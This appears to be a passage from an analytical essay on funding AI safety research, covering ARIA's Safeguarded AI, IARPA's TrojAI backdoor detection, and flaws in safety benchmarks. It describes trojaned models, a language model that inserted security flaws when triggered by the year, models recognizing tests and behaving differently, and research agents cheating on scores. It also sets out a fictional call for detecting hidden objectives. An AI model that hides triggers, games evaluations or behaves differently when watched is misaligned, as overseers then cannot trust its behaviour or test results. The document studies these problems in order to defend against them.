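ARIA held the program's first workshop in December 2023. The agency prepared five groups of mathematical questions, and the participants added seven more, mostly about how to combine different kinds of models in one language. The workshop seems to have tested the mathematics more than the demand for it. Dalrymple published a draft thesis in February 2024 and asked for comments. In response to concerns about whether anyone could apply the work, he moved the call for applications from last to second, so that potential users could influence the tools before other teams built them.

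He divided the program into three technical areas, each of which was supposed to answer an objection:

| Area | Objection | Planned demonstration | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding (languages, software and proof checking) | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Experts who are not mathematicians use a tool to model their own systems | Continues with more money and a wider scope |
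| Machine learning | An AI that provably meets a specification could not compete economically | In simulation, a controller with verified safety limits outperforms uncertified ones | ARIA cancelled it |
| Applications | Nobody would use such a system | An organization keeps one in everyday operation | First-phase projects keep their funding; cybersecurity replaces the planned second phase |

These demonstrations resemble the "exams" in the Heilmeier questions, but they contain few numbers. The most specific figures in the thesis are about beliefs. Dalrymple estimated that experts expected safe AI of this kind to take 30 years and to deliver 3 percent of the economic value of unconstrained AI. He hoped a successful program would change those beliefs to 13 years and 6 percent. In his simplified game-theoretic model, rival AI developers would then have good reason to agree on the safer route.

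Unlike ARPA-E's program directors, Dalrymple did not work back from these conditions to something a laboratory can measure. He let the people affected by each application decide the acceptable probability of harm, p. This is reasonable because a power grid and a clinical trial carry different risks, but it meant the teams had no common figure to aim for.

The thesis is more specific about which applications to choose. A suitable problem should come in several sizes, from almost trivial to too large for any current method. Operators should already have a way of handling it, so that the new system can be compared with existing practice. Solving the largest version should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. A team could then show progress by moving up to larger problems, much as a fusion team in BETHE moved up its milestones.

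ARIA planned to spend up to £3.5 million on theory in the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards (Innovate UK Business Connect, *Safeguarded AI*, 2024). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project page lists 22 theory projects. A further call offered £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the software and its user interface (Innovate UK Business Connect, *Safeguarded AI*, 2025). By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

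The largest award, £18 million for machine learning, was to go to a single organization. Dalrymple wanted this work done in a secure environment because a reliable way to make AI follow any specification would also help people who wanted it to do harm. A board with a duty to humanity as a whole would decide what to publish. ARIA paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It then opened the competition to everyone, with a deadline of October 1, 2025 (ARIA, 2025).

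### Why ARIA cancelled the machine learning work

Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably not choose any of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and Gur agreed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published that November, Dalrymple said that the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop, whether or not ARIA paid for them.

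In ARPA-E's terms, the white space was closing. Stopping before the award saved ARIA from paying for work that it expected others to do anyway, and few funders would have moved so fast. But Dalrymple's evidence was indirect. He cited measurements by METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of the software tasks an AI can complete. An AI that writes software well might also be good at proving things about software, but it still might not be able to produce a controller for an electricity grid and prove that the controller is safe.

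ARIA later canceled the second phase of the applications work as well, for a different reason. The plan had assumed that society might keep the most dangerous AI systems from becoming openly available, so that people would use powerful AI mainly through safeguards such as the gatekeeper. ARIA concluded that rapid progress had proved this assumption wrong. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that an international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely.

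If AI companies develop the missing abilities themselves, the gatekeeper becomes cheaper to build. But if anyone can obtain a powerful model and run it without a gatekeeper, building one does much less to reduce the danger. The second problem is more damaging to the original thesis, because the program could not solve it even if its technical work succeeded.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the beginning, succeeded Dalrymple as program director, and he became an adviser. ARIA moved the £18 million into the scaffolding work, which it renamed "tooling." The program now aims to build an open-source system in which many AI agents can write mathematical models and proofs in parallel, with a database that accepts a theorem only if its proof is valid. Dalrymple hopes AI companies will also use the tools to train their models. An AI model that must prove its code correct in every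 case has fewer ways to cheat than one that only has to pass a set of tests.

### A new problem: proving that software is secure

ARIA turned to cybersecurity for its applications work. AI is making it easier for attackers to find weaknesses in software, and engineers already know how to prove some software secure. DARPA's HACMS program did so about a decade ago for vehicle control systems, including a helicopter's, which then withstood determined attacks by hired testers. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

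The obstacle is the amount of work verification takes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals (May 2026) reports that verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. ARIA thinks AI can do much of the search for proofs. In one benchmark it cites, AI models wrote verified programs from a specification for 82 percent of tasks in one programming language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third.

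ARIA offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams," at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one independent "red team." In each eight-week cycle, a blue team spends six weeks building a piece of software and proving it secure, the red team attacks it for a week, and the blue team spends the last week studying the results and choosing a harder target with ARIA. The targets can therefore keep up with advances in AI.

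The call lists nine considerations for judging a project, such as the realism of the threats it addresses and whether AI expands what the team can prove. None is a numerical target, though ARIA could have based one on the seL4 figures. ARIA expects most teams to have two to four people working for 10 to 15 months. At seL4's pace, such a team would verify only about 600 to 1,700 lines, so ARIA could have asked for ten times as many. But ARIA may have been right not to set a line target, because it would reward teams for choosing long, easy programs.

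The red team provides independent evidence, much as the shared measurement teams did in ARPA-E's fusion programs. A company's own proof shows only that its software meets the specification, and a skilled attacker may find something the specification left out. One week is a short time to look for such gaps, even though the red team can study the work during the six weeks of building. ARIA planned for the red team to handle three to five blue teams at once, but by November 2026 the agency was funding eight cybersecurity projects for £22 million, so the red team may have less time for each system than planned.

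According to its *Safeguarded AI* funding notice, ARIA was still accepting applications from blue teams and reviewing them every quarter. The cybersecurity projects were at most a few months old. Of the earlier applications projects, ARIA highlights one on medicine supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their work. The team is now testing systems with companies. This is useful preparation, but not yet the working system with a safety guarantee that Dalrymple had planned to demonstrate.

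### TrojAI: finding hidden triggers

A model with a "trojan," or backdoor, behaves normally until it encounters a trigger that an attacker has chosen. IARPA's *TrojAI* program description gives the example of an image model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but has learned to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. Ordinary tests would miss this unless the test images happened to include the patch.

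IARPA presented the program to potential applicants in February 2019, published its call in May and began work in 2020. Few researchers had studied the problem by then. IARPA narrowed it further by concentrating on finished models and mostly leaving aside the search for poisoned training data, because government agencies often use models built by others and can't inspect the data behind them. Its stated goal was software that could detect trojans quickly, accurately and robustly before anyone deployed a model.

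Four lead contractors developed the detectors: ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. Four other organizations, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested them. The testers trained many models, planted trojans in some and scored the contractors' software on how well it identified those models. They kept the test models hidden and published the scores on a leaderboard that outside researchers could also enter.

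The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered language tasks, object detection, game-playing agents and software for spotting malicious files. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how the testers decided which poisoned models to include. For a round on large language models in April 2024, a trigger had to work more than 95 percent of the time, and the model had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when no trigger was present.

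Those thresholds ensured that every poisoned model contained a working trojan and was otherwise usable. They also made the test unlike some real attacks, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times, or on many users, may be satisfied if it works occasionally. Reese and colleagues point out that trojans that work only occasionally need fewer poisoned examples and may be harder to notice. The testers later ran separate experiments on them.

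### What the rounds showed

The contractors used two main methods. The first is to search a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for statistical oddities. This is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison, but a trojan's traces are too faint in large models. The second, trigger inversion, is to work backward from a suspicious behavior to an input that would cause it. This takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

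Neither method transferred easily. A detector that worked on images often failed on language, and the teams had to do substantial work for each new kind of model. The researchers also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognize cows, and an attacker could exploit this shortcut just like a planted trojan. It would be misleading to count a detector's flag on such a model as a false alarm, because the weakness is real.

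The report's most encouraging result on language models comes from a smaller study of 40 models by the test teams. They gave each model text with and without its trigger and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading. They averaged the activations for each group and used the difference to score new text:

score = activations × (average with trojan active − average without)

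The multiplication is a dot product, which is large when the new activations point in the same direction as the difference. The testers evaluated the scores using ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text that sets off the trojan scores higher than one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The average ROC-AUC was 0.935 at the best layer of each model.

This score is high, but the testers already knew each trigger and needed examples of it. The method could be used to watch for a known trojan, but a buyer could not use it to check whether a new model contained one. Picking the best layer after seeing the test results also inflated the score somewhat. The score depended heavily on how the testers had planted the trojan. It averaged 0.998 when they trained the model to produce the harmful output immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the output could come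 anywhere later in the text.

People may also struggle to understand what a detector finds. In a 2024 competition, TrojAI researchers reconstructed triggers from an image model with known trojans, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options. They recognized a clownfish 92 percent of the time but an apple only 3 percent, below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. The researchers' method still came second on average.

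Detecting trojans was not enough, because large models are expensive and an agency that finds a trojan in one may not want to discard it. In 2022 IARPA extended the program and added work on removing trojans, with dedicated test rounds in 2024. The removal methods reduced the danger, but nobody could be sure that a repaired model had no trojans left. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

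Reese and colleagues are even more pessimistic about large language models. IARPA could start working on these only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023. A trigger for a language model can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, so there are far too many possibilities to search. Reese and colleagues conclude that this makes the traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible." They also describe an experiment in which language models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Dalrymple had cited the same experiment in 2024 as evidence that current safety techniques were unreliable.

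TrojAI therefore made most of its progress on kinds of models that are no longer the main worry. The 2019 design was not at fault, because few people then expected language models to become so important so soon. The program also produced datasets that other researchers use, although it drew less outside participation than IARPA had hoped.

### Calls that list research areas

Other funders have invited work on many problems rather than choosing one. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) requested proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million. The areas included theoretical questions about how models learn, as well as monitoring models' activations, which TrojAI's testers had tried. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, and they chose their own questions and measures of success.

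The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, opened its Alignment Project that July with £15 million, offering grants of £50,000 to £1 million. It listed research questions from fields including complexity theory, economics and cognitive science, partly to attract people who had never worked on AI safety. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had announced about 60 awards.

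Neither call set a common performance target. Both fall between ARPA-E's focused programs and its open calls, since the funder says which subjects matter but lets applicants decide what to achieve. If progress in AI makes one of the 21 areas pointless, work in the other 20 can continue. Safeguarded AI was more fragile because its parts depended on one another. Its applications teams were supposed to use AI systems from the £18 million project, which ARIA canceled while those teams were still preparing.

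This flexibility makes it hard to tell which projects did best. TrojAI's testers could rank several teams' detectors by running them on the same hidden models, but there is no such test for comparing a proof in complexity theory with an experiment on activations. It may take years to find out whether either made an AI system safer. Both calls are also too recent for their awards to have produced much beyond early papers.

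### How well the designs held up

Safeguarded AI and TrojAI both changed direction because of progress in general-purpose AI that neither program caused. IARPA could put a new kind of model into TrojAI's next test round without changing the program's purpose. ARIA had based its plan for Safeguarded AI on a prediction about what AI companies would fail to develop, and had to rewrite the program's thesis when the prediction looked wrong. Safeguarded AI's eight-week cycles are closer to IARPA's approach, but each blue team has its own target, so the results will be harder to compare.

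Neither program is evidence that a funder can set an AI safety target and keep it for three or four years. Safeguarded AI dropped its planned demonstration in the physical world before any team had attempted it. TrojAI kept its goal of detecting trojans and made real progress in smaller models, but detection became harder as the models changed.

Nearly all the evidence comes from people involved in the programs. IARPA's staff, contractors and testers wrote TrojAI's final report. The test scores are more trustworthy than the report's general conclusions because the contractors did not score their own work. For Safeguarded AI, the main source is ARIA's own explanations of its decisions. The red team's reports will be the first regular outside check on the program's results.

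Even TrojAI's scores do not show whether IARPA's design caused the progress. Researchers elsewhere were also developing detectors, and interest in the subject grew quickly after 2019. Outsiders could submit detectors to the leaderboard, so an evaluator could compare them with the contractors' detectors in each round. If the outsiders did as well, the shared tests were probably worth more than the contracts, and a funder could provide them for much less money.

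## Whether the method fits AI safety research

To use ARPA-E's method in AI safety, a funder would need a neglected problem, a workshop that could test the idea, and a numerical target worth reaching. Researchers have already listed many problems and hold large meetings about them. Setting the target is the hard part, because AI safety has no agreed measure that could serve as a target the way price does in energy.

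### Finding what others neglect

Some of the information a program director would need is public. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reviews papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. IAPS counts 61 such papers from January 2022 to July 2024, about two a month across the three companies.

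A program director could start with the approaches that have few papers and, as ARPA-E's program directors do, call the people who would know whether anyone is working on them. The calls would help because companies don't publish everything they do, and universities or nonprofits may be working on whatever the companies leave out.

IAPS also asked researchers what deserved more money. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Only 53 took part. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

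- Importance: solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or does more than $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise." These areas came out on top, with the number of ratings in brackets:

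| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
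| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The order means little with so few ratings. If one person had given the top area a 3 for importance instead of a 5, it would have fallen to sixth. The survey team also recruited mainly by inviting people who had written well-known papers in each area, so many respondents were probably rating their own subject. It is unsurprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable.

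The ratings also didn't account for how much money an area already received, so a crowded field could score as well as a neglected one. For example, AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes were already testing models for dangerous abilities in 2025, though O'Brien and colleagues think the work needed more money.

Their data are more useful for telling an overlooked problem from an intractable one. Respondents rated several areas as very important but hard to advance with $10 million. These included controlling access to AI systems (4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability) and eliciting latent knowledge, which means extracting what a model has learned even when its answers don't reveal it (4.25 and 3.25). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such areas need larger programs lasting several years. Ten million dollars is the bottom of ARPA-E's usual range for a program, so a low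 rating at that budget doesn't rule an area out.

A low rating can also mean that nobody knows what to do with the money. A program director could check by asking the skeptics what would change their minds. If they say more computers and engineers, the problem may only need funding. If they say a new idea, a few small exploratory awards make more sense than a full program.

Some problems stay neglected because of incentives. O'Brien and colleagues point out that AI developers can benefit from understating what their models can do, since a more capable model may face stricter rules. Companies may therefore spend too little on finding abilities that a model conceals. Sixteen respondents rated this area, more than rated any other, and gave it 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. Such incentives are a better reason for a public program than a low count of papers, because the neglect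 they cause will probably continue.

Other gaps close quickly. ARIA canceled its £18 million machine learning award because it expected AI companies to do the work anyway. A program director in AI safety therefore has to predict what the companies will do over the next three years and check that prediction more often than a program director in energy would.

### From a list of priorities to a program

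AI safety already has meetings that bring together rival companies, governments and academics. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss research priorities. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a committee of eight, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, drafted a list of priorities. They based it on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, and on earlier lists from companies, government institutes and academics. All the participants received the draft, and the organizers revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments.

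The result covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It records what a wide range of experts agree on, which is useful to a program director who is new to the field. But recording agreement favors topics that few people object to. An ARPA-E program director, by contrast, brings one premise to a workshop and hopes to learn what is wrong with it.

The Singapore list also has no ranking, budgets, deadlines or baselines. A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to a longer list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a fourth area, making society more resilient to AI failures and misuse, because recent incidents had shown that prevention has gaps. Adding an area to the list doesn't require dropping another, whereas a program director with $30 million has to leave out most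 of the list.

For example, the 2026 edition calls for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. It suggests removing the clues that give tests away, making tests harder to game, watching for suspicious behavior, and designing controls that future systems will find hard to evade. To turn this into a program, someone would have to choose one of these approaches, measure how often current models recognize a test, and decide how far that rate must fall. Workshop participants could then debate whether that target was achievable.

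Employees of leading AI companies took part in both meetings, and a program workshop would need them too, since they know the newest models best. But they would also have an interest in targets their products could meet. The 2026 edition argues that rivals can still cooperate on safety because everyone suffers from accidents, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. That is plausible for research on accidents in general but less convincing for a test that could delay a company's next product, so the program director would also want people at the workshop who don't sell AI.

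### Targets without a price

AI safety has no incumbent price that a program director could work backward from. A company can't buy a unit of safety, and no one knows how many more points on a safety test would mean that a catastrophe is half as likely.

ARPA-E's fusion milestones didn't depend on cost either, but physicists can calculate the triple product a plasma needs to produce net energy. Safety researchers have no equation linking a benchmark score, the result of a standard test, to the risk of harm, so the fusion milestones are weak support for setting numerical targets in safety research.

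A safety score may not even measure safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether models did better on safety benchmarks simply because they were more capable. They first gathered each model's results on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and put them on a common scale. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of these results along which the models differed most:

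capability score = weight₁ × result₁ + weight₂ × result₂ + …

This single score captured about 71 percent of the variation among the 26 chat models. Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the more capable model always scores as safer, and −1 means it always scores as less safe.

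| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, a skill used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
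| GCG attacks on HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests despite computer-generated text designed to defeat the refusal | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability, so a company could present a bigger model as progress on safety. They called this "safetywashing."

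A benchmark with a high correlation may still be useful, since models may become more truthful as they learn more, and the companies with the best models may also do the most safety training. But for a funder, a high correlation is a sign that AI companies will probably reach the target without help. Benchmarks with low or negative correlations are more promising places to look for white space. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so a program director would have to repeat the analysis on current ones.

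The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. Suppose a funder wants models to know how sure they should be. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and what happened. In its simplest form, it has two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement term

The calibration error is zero if the model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. The refinement term is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). A perfectly calibrated model that is always 70 percent confident therefore scores 0 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and one that is always 90 percent confident scores 0.09. Lower scores are better, and the second is less than half the first even though both models are perfectly calibrated. A target for calibration error alone would avoid this mistake.

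A funder can also require every team to improve the same fixed model, so that nobody gains by switching to a more capable one. Ren and colleagues doubt that such rules last, because researchers have often ignored them when comparing published results. A funding agency is better placed to enforce such a rule, since it can write it into the award.

Later work has found further problems with safety benchmarks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares 18 models on three safety benchmarks for AI agents. The benchmarks ranked the models very differently, with a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks. On one of them, a rule that flagged every case as unsafe would have beaten five models, because the scoring formula gave no credit for not flagging safe cases. Averaging several benchmarks hides such disagreements. HELM Safety combines five benchmarks into one number that people commonly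 read as a measure of how safe a model is, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026).

The right answer can also depend on a model's abilities. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which may count as less safe than the much weaker GPT-2 because GPT-2 could never have helped anyone design a weapon. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) attributes some of the difficulty to safety concepts, which tend to be more subjective than the skills other benchmarks measure. People agree more readily on whether a sum is correct than on whether an answer is harmful.

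### Models that recognize tests, and tests that wear out

Unlike a battery, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that some advanced models can recognize a test and change their behavior. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that its results therefore could not provide reliable evidence of alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals people intend. A team could meet a safety target with a model that behaves well only during tests.

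Tests also become less useful over time. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes a cycle in which researchers introduce new benchmarks and developers then game or saturate them. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. What a test measures can also change. ANLI, a test of language understanding, was built from examples that the best models of the time got wrong. Ren and colleagues found that by 2024 its scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability, although it may have measured something distinct from general capability in earlier models.

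A safety target could therefore become useless before a three-year project ends. The best response is to plan from the start to replace it, as TrojAI's testers did with each new round. Changing the target makes progress harder to track, because a lower score in the next round may mean a worse method or a harder test. Testers can reduce this problem by running the leading methods on both the old and new tests.

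### When AI systems do the research

Once researchers have a usable score, AI systems may be able to do much of the remaining work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic, its fellows program and the University of California, Berkeley. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, inventing facts and revealing private information. For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small language model.

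The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate system scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents used the score to plan their next attempt. They could see one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that they had achieved:

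share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined these shares using a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, closing 40 percent of one gap and 10 percent of the other gives √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, or 20 percent. Closing 50 percent of one and none of the other gives zero, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

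The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and in almost all of the longer conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving each up to eight hours. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, because they could learn from each result, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw it tested. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

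An agent still cost far less to run than a researcher, at about $4 an hour compared with $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the processors used for training, while one researcher's eight-hour proposal could cost $1,200.

If results like these hold more widely, deciding what to work on and how to score it becomes a larger part of the job. Two findings support this. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. When agents tried to improve only one benchmark, their methods did not generalize, so the people who chose varied tests contributed something the agents' effort could not replace. But cheap experiments also make project choice less important, since a funder can try dozens of approaches instead of a few.

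However, the evidence covers a narrow set of problems. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that many people had studied and that had public benchmarks, so these were not white space. They had to validate the benchmarks first, and the $4 an hour doesn't include that work. They also warn that some failures may appear only when an AI agent works for days, which would make each experiment much slower and more expensive.

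Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute raise a more serious difficulty in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that researchers can never measure the alignment of a very advanced AI directly, because it isn't safe to let the AI get into a position to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results mean. These judgments can be systematically wrong, and AI systems trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

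Several reassuring results may also share one flaw. Suppose ten tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if the tests fail independently, but one in ten if they all fail for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to have more of these shared flaws, since the agents may have the same training.

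Both papers can be right, because Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that people can already measure, while Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with those they can't. Together they suggest that cheaper research makes a good score more valuable but a bad one more dangerous, because hundreds of automated attempts are more likely to find its loopholes. In Chen's study, monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Active management is still necessary because someone has to supervise the work. Designing the score may not remain a human job, since Bowkis and colleagues expect later AI systems to propose their own measures and research directions.

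### An illustrative funding announcement

The following announcement is a fictional example, and its figures, including the baseline, are invented. It concerns hidden objectives, which are goals that a model pursues while appearing to do what its users want.

| Part of the call | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Problem | Given a model's weights but not its training data, determine whether it has a hidden objective and describe that objective |
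| Funding | $24 million over three years: $3 million for each of six teams and $6 million for independent testers |
| Baseline | Before full applications are due, the testers run the best published methods on a set of practice models. The best one finds 30 percent of hidden objectives, with false alarms on 5 percent of clean models |
| Entry level | An applicant's method must at least match the baseline on the practice models |
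| Exit level | Find 65 percent of hidden objectives, with false alarms on no more than 5 percent of clean models, and correctly describe at least half of the objectives found |
| Held-out test | 200 models that no team has seen, half with hidden objectives. The clean models receive a similar amount of harmless extra training. Some objectives and training methods do not appear in the practice set |
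| Replacement rule | When any method finds 90 percent, the testers have three months to introduce a harder set, including models trained to evade the leading detectors. They run the best methods on both sets |
| Early ending | If outside teams match the funded teams in two consecutive rounds, the agency stops funding detectors and pays only for the tests |

The exit level is halfway between the baseline and a perfect result. The limit on false alarms stops a team from succeeding by flagging every model. The clean models also get extra training, so a team can't succeed just by detecting that a model has been altered. All the teams examine the same models, so no team can score better because its target model is newer and more capable.

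Even 200 models would leave some uncertainty. A detector that finds 65 percent of hidden objectives on average could easily score anywhere from 56 to 74 percent on a sample of 100. A detector with an actual false alarm rate of exactly 5 percent would exceed the limit by chance almost 40 percent of the time. The testers would need more clean models, or the program director would have to treat narrow misses as inconclusive.

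### Where the program would probably fail

A company might not be able to decide whether to release a model even with a detector that meets the target. Suppose 1 in 100 models has a hidden objective and a company tests 10,000 models with a detector that just reaches the exit level. It would find 65 of the 100 hidden objectives and raise 495 false alarms, so nearly nine out of ten warnings would be wrong. If the detector found nothing in a model, the chance that the model had a hidden objective would fall from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm the model could do, and there is no market price to judge it against. The true share of models with hidden objectives is also unknown.

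The program might also produce detectors that work only on the testers' own models. The testers must plant the objectives to know the right answers, but an objective that develops by accident during ordinary training may leave different traces. TrojAI had a milder version of this problem, since one method's accuracy depended heavily on how the testers had planted the trojan. New test sets would help only if the testers could think of different enough ways to plant an objective.

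The most likely failure is that a detector passes every round and then misses a hidden objective in a more capable model. Such a model might recognize the audit and behave differently, and the testers could not safely build one to check. A program director could reserve part of the budget for auditing new commercial models, if companies agreed to provide the weights. If the detector found nothing, though, the testers could not tell whether it had missed a hidden objective or there was none.
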